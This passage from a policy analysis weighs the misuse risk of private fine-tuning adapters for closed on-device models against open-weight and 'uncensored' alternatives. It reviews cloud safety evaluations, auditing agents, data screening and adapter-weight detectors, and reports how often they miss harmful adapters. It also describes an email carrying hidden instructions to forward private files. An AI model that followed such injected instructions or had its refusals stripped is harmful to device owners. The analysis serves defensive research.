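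The larger model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion weights but uses only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. The full model stays in flash storage, where a phone keeps its photos and apps. For each prompt, a small part of the model picks "experts", groups of weights suited to that prompt. The device copies those experts into working memory, alongside the weights used for every prompt, and the model uses both to write its answer. The choice of experts is updated from time to time during writing. Krause's *Apple Foundation Modelle* reports that this model needs an iPhone 17 Pro or one of certain iPads and Macs. Apple staff confirmed on a developer forum that cheaper hardware gets the smaller model.

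The larger model, with 20 billion weights, can probably store more knowledge than one with 4 billion, even though it uses a similar amount of computation for each word. That could matter to someone who needs specialist facts for misuse. But Apple's published results for this model cover only speech. Listeners rated its voice 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for the old system, and graders preferred its dictation by 44.7% to 17.6%. Apple promised updated benchmarks in a technical report "later this summer", but does not appear to have published the report by early December.

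*Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) reports an outside test of the model beside open models on a MacBook Pro. Apple's model finished last of four on 20 maths problems, though it used about a third of the energy of the best open one. The test was small, and maths is a poor guide to the model's strengths, since Apple, in its developer guide, warns against using it for basic maths, code or logical reasoning. That warning is mildly reassuring, because someone who wanted malware would need code and reasoning.

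Simon's memory measurements suggest that Apple's model could have an advantage on phones. Just after a long request, Apple's model and its safety models together held 2 GiB of memory, while an open model of the same class held about 15 GiB. Simon's laptop had 48 GB and could run either, but a phone with 12 GB could not hold the open one. On an iPhone 17 Pro, Apple's model might therefore draw on 20 billion weights while the open alternatives had far fewer, and someone who wanted to misuse a model and had no other device might get more from Apple's. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of what the closed and open models can do on such a phone. Any advantage has no immediate consequence, since outsiders cannot load adapters on Apple's current systems, but it would matter if Apple let them do so again.

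### Gemini Nano 4 and its open relative

Google is the clearest case because it has published the weights of the models that Gemini Nano 4 is built on. Gemma 4 comes in two sizes for phones, E2B for speed and E4B for harder tasks. Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) matches them to the two closed versions, Nano 4 Fast and Nano 4 Full. The open files are 4.2 and 5.9 GB, small enough for a phone with 12 GB of memory.

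Chou and Chang told developers that code written for Gemma 4 would automatically work on Nano 4. The advantage they describe for the closed version is efficiency. In Android Authority's test of a preview on a Pixel 10 Pro XL, Nano 4 Fast produced about 19 tokens (word fragments) per second, Nano 4 Full about 5, and the previous Nano about 10. Speed might help someone who wants to generate thousands of messages, but that person could also leave an open model running overnight on a laptop.

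Google has not explained exactly how Nano 4's closed weights differ from Gemma 4's open ones, and it may have trained Nano 4 further, so the two models could differ on some tasks. But it would be surprising if Nano 4 were much better at a harmful task, since Google wants it to summarize, answer questions and handle reminders, which Gemma 4 already does.

The open model, Gemma 4, also runs on more phones than the closed Nano 4. In August 2026 Google listed only seven phones that support Nano 4, four in the Pixel 11 series and three Samsung foldables (Keverenge, 2026, *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*). Many people with other Android phones can try Gemma 4 in Google's AI Edge Gallery app.

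### What the same person could run instead

Most phones can hold only a small model. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the limit for flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola at roughly 4 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each. Models of that size have become much more capable. Tunguz (2026) found in *Pocket Power* that Gemma 4 E4B matched GPT-4o, once OpenAI's leading model, on a coding test 23 months after GPT-4o came out. The test is old, and a match on it doesn't mean the two models are equally good at everything.

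A misuser has more choice on a laptop. ケータイ Watch's *グーグル「Gemma 4 12B」発表、メモリー16GBで動作するAIモデル* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a Gemma 4 model with 12 billion weights that runs in 16 GB of memory. At the expensive end, *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, although the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same.

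These are some of the alternatives on particular devices:

| Device | Closed on-device model | Open-weight alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 11 | Gemini Nano 4 | Gemma 4 E2B or E4B |
| iPhone 17 Pro | Apple's 20-billion-weight model | Probably a model of about 4 billion weights |
| Laptop with 16 GB | Phi Silica or one of Apple's models | Gemma 4 12B |
| MacBook Pro with 128 GB | Apple's 20-billion-weight model | DeepSeek V4 Flash |

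The closed model has an obvious size advantage only in the iPhone row. On the larger MacBook, the open model is probably much stronger, given the results Simon got with less memory.

People can also run open models on a desktop computer with a good graphics card. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that one gaming card costing under $2,500 could run open models as good as the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular tests.

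### How far open models trail the closed frontier

The largest open models are even further ahead, though they trail the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI put their average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported a smaller gap of 5 points on the same index on 1 September.

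More recent estimates of the gap vary with the model and the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on 3 December and found that the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched what the best closed models had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. *How far behind are open models* found a delay of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

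Open models are further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A UK government institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

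None of these delays measures what a private adapter would add. The closed models at the frontier run in data centres, and a phone owner cannot train a private adapter for them. If phone models are about 23 months behind the frontier and the best open models about 4, then the best open models are about 19 months ahead of phone models. This estimate is rough because the 23-month figure comes from one coding test and the 4-month figure from a general index. Even so, it would be misleading to cite the frontier's lead over open models as evidence that closed models, including those on phones, are more dangerous than open ones.

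For someone who owns only a phone, the fairest comparison is between models that fit on it. Amazon Ergo would not fit, because its roughly 1.1 trillion weights would take up about 550 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. But a determined misuser with money could rent a server and run a model of that size without the developer seeing what it wrote. Comparing only models that fit on a phone may therefore overstate the risk the closed model adds, because it leaves out stronger open models that many determined misusers could use.

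Those stronger models matter a great deal for serious hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an experiment with Firefox security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 turned fixes for six releases into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal with that budget would have little reason to train an adapter for a phone's model unless the adapted model could do something similar.

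### Access to personal data and apps

Benchmarks usually test a model on its own, but a phone's assistant may be able to search its owner's messages or act in other apps. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Gemini Nano 4 is finally here with Samsung's latest foldables* that Nano 4 powers features such as task automation on Samsung's new phones. With such access, a model that no longer refused harmful requests could look through someone's messages for blackmail material, or write to everyone in their contacts. A more capable open model without the same access might be less useful for this kind of misuse.

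But an adapter does not necessarily give its user this access. In Apple's framework, app developers connect a model to data and actions by writing "tools", pieces of code for jobs such as looking up a calendar entry. When the model requests a tool, the framework runs the code and returns the result to the model. An adapted model in version 26 could presumably use the tools in its own app, within the permissions the device's owner had given that app. Nothing in Apple's description of tool calling gives apps access to the personal data or actions available to Siri.

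An outside adapter would probably not have changed Siri either. Simon found that Apple still uses its own small adapters for specific purposes, including one for apps that call the model. This suggests that an adapter loaded by one app would not affect the system's other features, though Apple's documents neither confirm this nor rule it out.

Open models can now use tool calling too. Apple's *Foundation Models framework* offers it for Apple's models and for models from other suppliers. A developer whose app lets Apple's model look up calendar entries can let an open model do the same, so the closed model has no special access in that setting.

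Chou and Chang said in April that the interface Android apps use to prompt the model would support tool calling. Google has not documented a way for outsiders to load an adapter, so an adapted Nano 4 cannot currently use those tools or the phone's task automation. Open models can already take some actions on the phone. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes a version of Gemma 4 E2B, made for the AI chip in Pixel phones, that can control smart-home devices and carry out hands-free commands on the Pixel 10.

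A future product could still give the closed model an advantage. Phones normally stop apps from reading each other's data, but the platform maker can exempt its own assistant. If phone owners could train an adapter for that assistant, the adapted model might be able to combine messages, photos and location in ways that an open model in an ordinary app could not.

A fraudster would gain only a little from this access, because fraudsters can copy the data on their own phones to a laptop and connect an open model to an email account and a web browser. The access would be more useful to someone holding another person's unlocked phone, such as a jealous partner. But that person might not need an adapter, because the assistant as shipped would probably answer a question like "Where was I on Friday night?", which it has no obvious reason to refuse.

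Access matters more when an owner weakens the safeguards by accident. If an assistant reads an email containing hidden instructions to forward the owner's private files, a model that has become more compliant might be more likely to follow them. Few such owners would otherwise have connected an open model to the same tools. The experiments on harmless training data mostly measured answers to harmful questions, so they provide little evidence about this danger. A platform maker could avoid much of it by using the adapter only for writing and leaving actions to the original model.

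### What would change the answer

For a given harmful task, a misuser's gain from the closed model is

gain = closed model's success rate − best success rate among open-weight models the person can run

with the refusals removed from every model. Suppose Apple's larger model could do some dangerous task 50% of the time, and the best open model for the same phone 10% of the time (invented figures). Someone with only the phone would gain 40 percentage points. Someone who also had a laptop with an open model that succeeded 60% of the time would gain nothing, since the closed model would be 10 points worse. The same adapter could therefore add risk in one person's hands and not in another's.

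The present answer would change if a closed on-device model became much better at a task useful for causing harm than any open model the same person could run. A lead in finding security flaws might count, even if the closed and open models had similar general scores, but a lead in dictation or photo editing would not.

Better compression could give a closed model a lead over open ones. *Apple talking to startup that could cram GPT-class AI into iPhone* (Chawake, 2026) reported in July that Apple was in talks with a company that claimed to have fitted a very large language model onto an iPhone. If the method works and only Apple can use it, open models for phones could fall behind. They could also fall behind if developers stopped publishing weights. Mozilla notes that Washington recently debated a ban on open models and decided against it. Under a ban, people would keep the open models they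 already had while closed models continued to improve.

Even a temporary lead could matter. If a phone's closed model stayed a year ahead of open models on a dangerous task, private adapters could give determined misusers a year of help they could not get elsewhere. Apple's 20-billion-weight model is the most obvious one to test, by comparing it on an iPhone 17 Pro with the best open model that fits the same phone.

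## How much work each route takes and how many people it reaches

A closed model that is no more capable than an open one could still add risk if people found it much easier to alter. So far, closed models have been harder to alter. The easiest way to get a model that rarely refuses is to download an open-weight one that someone has already altered, which is free and requires no training. Using Apple's or Microsoft's adapter tools takes far more work. But those tools were built for developers, and a feature that trained an adapter overnight with one tap could reach millions of people who would never use any of these routes.

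### What each route costs

Apple suggested using 100 to 1,000 examples to teach its model a basic task and more than 5,000 for a complex one. Training required a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory. Apple called these requirements "steep" and told developers to try better prompts before considering an adapter.

Microsoft recommends at least a few thousand examples for fine-tuning Phi Silica. The training job runs on Azure on a rented A100, a data-centre chip, and usually takes 45 to 60 minutes. Microsoft's guide doesn't list a price.

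Two developers published detailed accounts in 2026 of fine-tuning an open model at home, both for harmless purposes. One, writing on johnoreilly.dev, taught Gemma 4 E4B to comment on videos of golf swings. Google's much larger Gemini model generated the comments for the training set, which had only 103 examples. Training took about five minutes on a laptop with 64 GB of memory and used around 40 GB at its peak, partly because each example included four images.

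Most of the trouble came before and after those five minutes. At the learning rate most tutorials recommend, the model memorized its examples and then wrote the word "model" five hundred times in a row. To get the model onto a phone, the developer had to merge the adapter into it, compress the result to 8.35 GB and copy the file across by hand. Stronger compression would have halved the file, but it made the model repeat itself and invent details. The model took about 91 seconds to analyse each golf swing on a Pixel 10 Pro XL.

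Mayol (2026), in *Gemma on Android*, describes similar problems with an app that recognizes food in photos. The conversion for the phone ran out of memory on a computer with 31 GB, and with the wrong version of one software library it produced a model that wrote gibberish. A successful conversion took about 30 minutes, and the model then took several minutes per photo on a Pixel 8 Pro. Mayol recommends using Google's ready-made version if it is good enough.

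Both projects suggest that moving a home-trained model to a phone is harder than training it. Someone willing to use a laptop can skip that step. A private adapter would also avoid it, because the platform maker has already fitted the model to the phone. That would be a real convenience for someone who has only a phone.

Someone who downloads an altered model doesn't have to do the training either. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that altering a model used to take time and deep expertise, but that an automated tool can now do it in as little as a few minutes. The head of an AI security company told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 was enough.

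| | Apple's former toolkit | Phi Silica | Open model fine-tuned at home | Open model already altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 100 to 1,000 examples, or over 5,000 for complex tasks | At least a few thousand examples | 103 examples in the golf project | None |
| Hardware | Mac with 32 GB, or Linux machine with a graphics processor | A PC that runs Phi Silica, plus a rented chip | Laptop with 64 GB in the golf project | Ordinary laptop for the smaller models |
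| Training time | 69 minutes in one reported case | 45 to 60 minutes | About 5 minutes in the golf project | None |
| Money | The computer and a developer membership | The PC and Azure's charges | The computer | The computer |
| Skill | Some Python | Formatting data and setting up a cloud job | Python, file conversion and much debugging | Downloading and opening a file |
| Open to outsiders on current systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

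The training times show that computing time is a minor obstacle on every route, but they come from different tasks and machines, so they don't show which route is fastest for the same job. Money isn't much of an obstacle either. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that spent less than $200 in 2024 to remove most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion weights, which is far too large for a phone.

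A determined misuser with a laptop therefore saves no work by training a private adapter. For someone with only a phone, the work saved by a future product would depend partly on what training data it accepts. If it trained only on messages the owner had sent, a person who wanted to remove its refusals would first have to send enough suitable messages, which is more work than downloading a file. If it accepted any document, the two routes might take about the same effort.

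### How many altered models there are

Several groups have counted altered models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Their totals range from about 3,500 to about 11,600. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to identify altered models from their descriptions and from the models and datasets used to build them. Sokhansanj searched for words that people use to advertise missing safeguards. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) combined a keyword search with a language model that sorted the results.

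| Source | Date of count | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including compressed copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Model pages with telltale words, including "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | Original altered models published since January 2024 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
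| NPR | May 2026 | Models altered by one popular technique | Over 6,000 |

Much of the disagreement is about copies. People often compress a model so that it will run on an ordinary computer, then publish the smaller version. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 such copies for each original, and compressed models make up about three quarters of the models Lin's team counted. Both classifications are also imperfect. 10a Labs did not have a person check the language model's sorting, and the classifier Lin's team built mistook Meta's ordinary Llama-3.2-1B for a model without safeguards.

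Altered models are hard to withdraw because other people copy them. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account that had published 936 of these models disappeared from Hugging Face, but other people's copies remained. About 41% of all the entries have between 3 and 8 billion weights, which puts many of them close in size to the models on phones.

An altered model doesn't always comply. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied 80.0% of the time on average, and the unaltered ones 19.2%. In a similar test by Lin's team, the rates were 69% and 23%. Someone intent on misuse might have to try more than one model, but that would take only time.

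### Downloads and people

Altered models are easy to get but are a small part of what people download. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads of altered models by September 2025, with figures missing for about a tenth of the models. A single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 mainstream open models and found more than 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026, roughly 70 times Sokhansanj's total for altered models.

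Lin's team reports an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which would come to about 179 million in total. That average is misleading because the ten most popular models on the list account for 85 million of the downloads. These ten include ordinary releases such as Mistral-7B, which many people presumably chose for reasons unrelated to refusals.

Nobody knows how many people these downloads represent. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and as Sokhansanj points out, one person may download the same model again for each new device or rented server. If users averaged 20 downloads each, a number chosen only for illustration, 43.1 million downloads would represent about 2.2 million people. Some people also use altered models through websites, without downloading anything. Lin's team identified 52 such sites, including an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users.

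It is also unclear how much harm these people do. On GitHub, where programmers share code, 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects built on altered models. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The rest could have both harmless and harmful uses, and the largest category was general chatbots. Some of the projects may have no users.

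### What happened when it became easier

Figures from 10a Labs suggest that people publish more altered models when altering one takes less work. People published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before the best-known automated tool came out in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of accounts publishing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

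The number of new software projects using altered models grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began several months before the tool appeared and coincided with improvements to a service that lets people install a model on their own computer with one command. 10a Labs concludes that the use of altered models depends more on how easily people can install them than on how many exist.

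This is only a correlation, and better open models came out during the same period. Still, it fits the worry that a built-in training button would attract newcomers. If hundreds of people started publishing altered models within five months because a tool saved them some programming, making fine-tuning nearly effortless on a phone could have a larger effect. Perhaps few of these newcomers would otherwise have fine-tuned an open model.

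But the same changes have made the open-model alternative easier for everyone who knows about it, which should increase the share of determined misusers who would use it instead. NPR describes a cybercrime forum where one user wanted to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another recommended the automated tool. This is one anecdote, but it shows how a fraudster who knows nothing about open models can learn about them by asking.

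### Image adapters as a precedent

Adapters for image models have been cheap and popular for several years, and some have caused harm on a large scale. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied models fine-tuned to make realistic pictures of a particular person, apparently without that person's consent.

The researchers first collected information on every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. They then took 15,349 versions of two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face, and labelled by hand which ones targeted real people. Finally, they compared the sites' rules with what the sites hosted, and looked at how much work it takes to make such a model.

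The "Celebrity" search found 34,439 models, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Of the models, 80% were tagged as LoRA adapters. Some creators used as few as 20 pictures, and according to one tutorial, training took 15 minutes on a computer with 24 GB of graphics memory. In the hand-labelled set, about 2,000 models targeted identifiable people, 96% of them women. Not all of the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

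Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out with better image quality and support for easy-to-train adapters. By December, people were adding almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models a month. A platform maker that combined a better model with easier training might see a similar jump in adapters of every kind, including harmful ones.

The figures on sharing may be the most relevant ones for private adapters. The 34,439 models came from only 2,804 accounts, about half of which had uploaded just one model. Each uploader's models were downloaded more than 5,300 times on average, so most people who used these adapters evidently didn't make them. Altered language models spread in much the same way. Sokhansanj found that 20 accounts supplied 86% of the downloads.

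If the platform maker tied each adapter to the phone it was made on, adapters couldn't spread like this, and anyone who wanted to misuse the model would have to train their own. People could still share a file of training examples, but each recipient would have to find it, load it and wait for the training to finish, which is more work than downloading an altered open model. For deliberate misuse, whether owners can share adapters may matter more than how easily they can make them.

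An image adapter also gives the model something it lacked, the appearance of a particular person, whereas an adapter that only weakens refusals adds no knowledge. An open model of the same size can probably do whatever the phone's model can. When image adapters first appeared, the only substitutes were older, slower methods such as Photoshop.

It is also hard to estimate harm from this study. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any pictures, so they couldn't tell how many models would produce sexual or convincing ones. They relied on tags, names and descriptions, which creators may have chosen to hide a model's purpose. They saw only public models and expect that many more are private. The number of pictures made from each download could also range from none to thousands.

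### How many devices run closed models

The devices that could offer private adapters far outnumber the likely users of altered models. By March 2026, Apple had shipped over 450 million iPhones that support Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features (Counterpoint Research, 2026). These phones can run Apple's closed model, though fewer are in use because some have broken or been put away. Google's Gemini Nano was on more than 140 million Android devices in April, according to jetstream.blog (2026).

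Apple's count of active devices is larger but less useful here, because it covers all the company's products, many of which are too old or too small to run the model. Apple (2026) counted more than 2.5 billion in January, and the company reported a new high in July without giving a figure.

Microsoft doesn't appear to publish how many PCs run Phi Silica. The number could grow quickly because the model now also works on ordinary Windows PCs with a suitable graphics processor, so far only from Nvidia. In its transparency note for Phi Silica, Microsoft warns that a larger user base makes harmful use more likely. It also says some of the new PCs may be shared, so one person's adapter could affect others.

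It is much harder to find out how many owners would turn on optional personalization. No platform maker seems to have published a figure for such a feature. The nearest evidence is Apple's statement on its January 2026 earnings call that a majority of users with enabled iPhones actively use Apple Intelligence, as reported in MacRumors' *Apple Reports Record-Setting 1Q 2026 Results* (2026). This is at most a rough upper limit, because someone who has a phone summarize an article may not want to train a model on their messages.

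Almost all eligible devices could use personalization if the platform maker turned it on by default, but very few might if owners had to find the setting, read a warning and leave the phone charging overnight.

### An estimate with invented numbers

A simple calculation can show how reach, accidents and misuse fit together. For each group of people,

added harm = people × (1 − substitution rate) × average harm per person

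The average harm is what one person in the group causes or suffers because of the adapter. Suppose that 200 million devices offer private adapters and 5% of owners use them, which gives 10 million people. All the inputs here are invented, including the ones in this table:

| | Accidental refusal loss | Determined misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 10 million | 1% | 0.1% |
| People affected | 100,000 | 10,000 |
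| Would have used an open model anyway | 0% | 90% |
| People added | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Private adapters add 100 times as many owners who lose safeguards by accident as determined misusers. The two groups therefore add equal harm if the average misuser does 100 times as much harm as the average owner who lost safeguards. If only 50% of the misusers would otherwise have used an open model, adapters add 5,000 misusers, and the two groups add equal harm if the average misuser does 20 times as much.

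In general, if a is the share of owners who lose refusals by accident, m the share who are determined misusers and s the misusers' substitution rate, the groups add equal harm when a misuser does

a / (m × (1 − s))

times the average accidental harm. This assumes, as the table does, that nobody in the accidental group would have used an open model. The number of devices and the take-up do not appear in the formula, because they affect both groups equally. They determine how much harm there is in total, but not which group a platform maker should worry about more.

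When the substitution rate is high, small changes in it change the result a lot. If 99% of the misusers would have used an open model, adapters add only 100 misusers, and each would have to do 1,000 times the average accidental harm. At 90%, adapters add 1,000 misusers, ten times as many. A survey would have trouble telling those two rates apart, even if misusers answered honestly.

A hundred times the average accidental harm may not be much, since most people whose models accidentally stop refusing will never ask for anything harmful. Suppose only 1 in 200 of them, or 500 of the 100,000, ever gets a dangerous answer that the original model would have refused. The average harm across the whole group would then be 1/200 of the harm from one such answer. A misuser would reach the 100-fold threshold by doing half as much harm as one such answer. On these numbers, a fraudster who robbed several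 people would do more harm than many of these accidents combined.

The balance could shift back toward accidental harm if adapters also made models more flattering or less accurate, because worse answers to ordinary questions could considerably raise the average accidental harm. But the phone could reduce the number of accidents by applying a correction to each new adapter. If the correction worked nine times out of ten, the accidental group would shrink to 10,000 people, and the threshold would fall from 100 to 10.

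The table leaves out people who misuse a model on impulse. Suppose they make up 0.2% of the 10 million, or 20,000 people, and 40% of them would have used an open model anyway. Private adapters would then add the other 12,000 as misusers, 12 times the number of determined misusers they would add. Most impulsive misusers would probably do less harm than a determined one, but a platform maker that considered only determined misusers would miss the larger group.

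Averages can also hide rare disasters. If 999 of the 1,000 added misusers did nothing serious and one did 100,000 times the average accidental harm, the two groups would still cause the same total harm. Such a case seems unlikely with a small model that can do little more than an open one, but with a much stronger model it could account for most of the estimated harm.

The number of devices is the only one of these inputs that is even roughly known. How often real owners accidentally remove the model's refusals, the share of misusers, their substitution rate and the average harm in each group are all guesses. A platform maker could fairly easily count how many owners turn the feature on without seeing what their adapters have learned. Substitution is much harder to measure, but police who examine a fraudster's phone and laptop could at least record whether they find an altered open model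 on either.

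## What a developer would gain from inspecting adapters

Comparing two hypothetical versions of the same phone shows what inspection is worth. On both, the owner can train an adapter, and the same system filter screens prompts and answers. They differ only in that the platform maker can inspect the adapter on one of them.

The filter has to be the same on both, because it works without inspection. *Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies ways to govern AI models in use, points out that a separate filter stays out of a fine-tuner's reach unless that person also controls the platform. Inspection therefore matters mainly for what the filter lets through, such as a phishing email. For deliberate misuse, its benefit is roughly

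cases prevented = harmful adapters × share the check catches × share of those owners who then give up

Researchers have measured the share that a check catches, but not the share of people who give up.

### What cloud services check

Companies that fine-tune models on their own servers already inspect what customers make. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4o and related models, describes two automatic checks. Before training, one system scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds any above a set severity. After training, another system runs simulated conversations with the new model to check for the same four kinds of harm. If the model produces too much of any of them, the customer cannot deploy it. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

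Microsoft also checks later use of some models it hosts, screening prompts and answers in real time if content filtering is on.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes how OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. One category covers advice on committing illegal acts, which is closer to fraud than anything on Microsoft's list. OpenAI probably tests refusals directly as well, because a log that a customer posted in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* includes a check called refusals_v3.

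The results can be inconsistent. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated an earlier fine-tuning job with the same data and settings, and the new model failed a test that the first model had passed. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing ones can start jobs only until 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down on 14 January, along with every customer's fine-tuned version. Microsoft promised to keep GPT-4o training open until at least the end of September 2026 and to run the finished models until 31 March 2027, but it is unclear whether it still accepts new jobs for that model. Azure still trains adapters for Phi Silica, but Microsoft's guide to that service mentions no comparable checks.

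### How much the checks catch

Neither company appears to publish how many harmful models its checks stop. The closest measure comes from *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, in which an AI agent rated eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The share of harmful models it caught depended on its tools and on how many false alarms the researchers allowed:

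| What the agent could use | Caught with 1% false alarms | Caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A standard set of harmful prompts | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Both, plus its own questions to the models | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| All tools, including prompts tailored to the training data | 56.2% | 60.1% |

A check limited to the data or to a standard test therefore misses most of these models. The agent did much better with the full set of tools because it could form a suspicion from the data and then test it on the model.

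These cases were difficult because the researchers chose attacks with training examples that basic content moderation would not flag. A file full of openly harmful requests should be easier to catch. The percentages are imprecise, since the 1% false alarm rate comes from one false alarm in 100 audits.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate would cause problems on phones. The estimate above used invented figures of 10 million owners who train adapters, 10,000 of them determined misusers. With those figures, a check that performed as well as the best one in the table would catch 5,620 misusers and flag 99,900 other people. Only about one in 19 flagged adapters would belong to a misuser. The platform maker could not reasonably ban everyone it flagged, and identifying the misusers among them would require someone to read a lot of private messages.

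A misuser could also try again. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, the chance that at least one of three attempts got through would be

1 − 0.562³ ≈ 82%

The company could reduce this by suspending people after one or two failures, but then it would lock out many innocent owners too.

Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. One harmless dataset taught a model Kashmiri, a language with little training text, and the model afterwards sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. The researchers counted a high score for it as an error because nobody had meant any harm, but the alarm would be useful to an owner who had lost safeguards by accident.

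### What a screen of the data misses

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its developer did not intend.

Accidental refusal loss is hard to screen for because the data that cause it often look innocent. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) therefore screens each example by its gradient, the change it would make to the model's weights, rather than by its topic. Examples with nothing obvious in common can push the weights in similar directions. The examples this method removed included failed attempts to use a tool and plain, direct answers, both possible causes of weaker safeguards. If direct answers are a cause, a screen for harmful words would miss them, and most people's messages contain many of them.

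Two methods, both called DataShield, also score examples before training. The first, *DataShield* (June 2026), measures how far an example would shift the model along a direction that represents compliance. The paper reports that fine-tuned models still recognize harmful prompts but comply more readily. The second, *DataShield* (July 2026), calculates its scores once and reuses the filtered data for different models. Models trained on Alpaca or Dolly with this method gave fewer harmful answers and stayed about as useful as after ordinary training.

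Using less data does not have the same effect. In one of the July paper's tests, a Phi-3 model gave harmful answers to 60.4% of one set of prompts after ordinary training. Training on a random subset of the data left that figure unchanged, while filtering the data with an existing method called SEAL cut it to 33.2%.

None of these methods needs a person to read the examples. A phone could in principle score its owner's messages and leave out the riskiest ones, although nobody seems to have tried this on real personal messages.

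### What the weights reveal

If the platform maker received the adapter but not the data, it could still learn something from the numbers. Mathematicians can split the correction BA into a sum of simple parts:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each part responds to one pattern, v, in the layer's input and adds a vector in one direction, u, to the layer's output, with strength σ. An adapter of rank 8 has at most eight such parts for each matrix it changes, so they are easy to compute without running the model.

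Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested whether these parts show that an adapter has weakened a model's refusals. The study used 38 adapters for one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is about the size of a phone's model:

- Ten were healthy, trained on answers that people had preferred.
- Eight came from preference training with the safety ratings reversed, so the model learned to favour the more harmful answer.
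- Six came from the same process with the helpfulness ratings reversed.
- Ten involved no training. Paul calculated a direction for weaker refusals or for flattery from the model's activations and wrote it straight into the adapter.
- Four were left over from an earlier trial, and the main analysis did not use them.

For each matrix, Paul computed the size of the change, how evenly the change was spread over its parts, and how closely its main directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. A simple classifier then learned to tell healthy adapters from altered ones. Its score was the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen altered adapter as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

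The classifier scored a perfect 1.00 on 11 adapters it had not seen. It could also tell adapters with reversed safety ratings from those with reversed helpfulness ratings, though this test had only five cases. The directions of the change were far more informative than its size.

A high suspicion score from the classifier was better evidence of unusual training than of danger. Models with reversed safety ratings complied with 26.6% of 330 harmful prompts on average, compared with 11.2% for healthy models. Across the 24 adapters that were healthy or came from preference training, the rank correlation between suspicion and harmful compliance was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between the groups, because the classifier scored nearly every adapter close to 0 or 1. Adapters with reversed helpfulness ratings scored just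 as high as those with reversed safety ratings, yet their models complied with only 15.3% of the harmful prompts.

The method failed completely on adapters made by calculation instead of preference training. A classifier trained on preference-trained adapters ranked every calculated adapter as healthier than every preference-trained one, for an AUC of 0.00. The calculated adapters may be a poor test, though, because the ones Paul ran with harmful prompts produced only gibberish. Paul recommends calibrating a detector separately for each training method.

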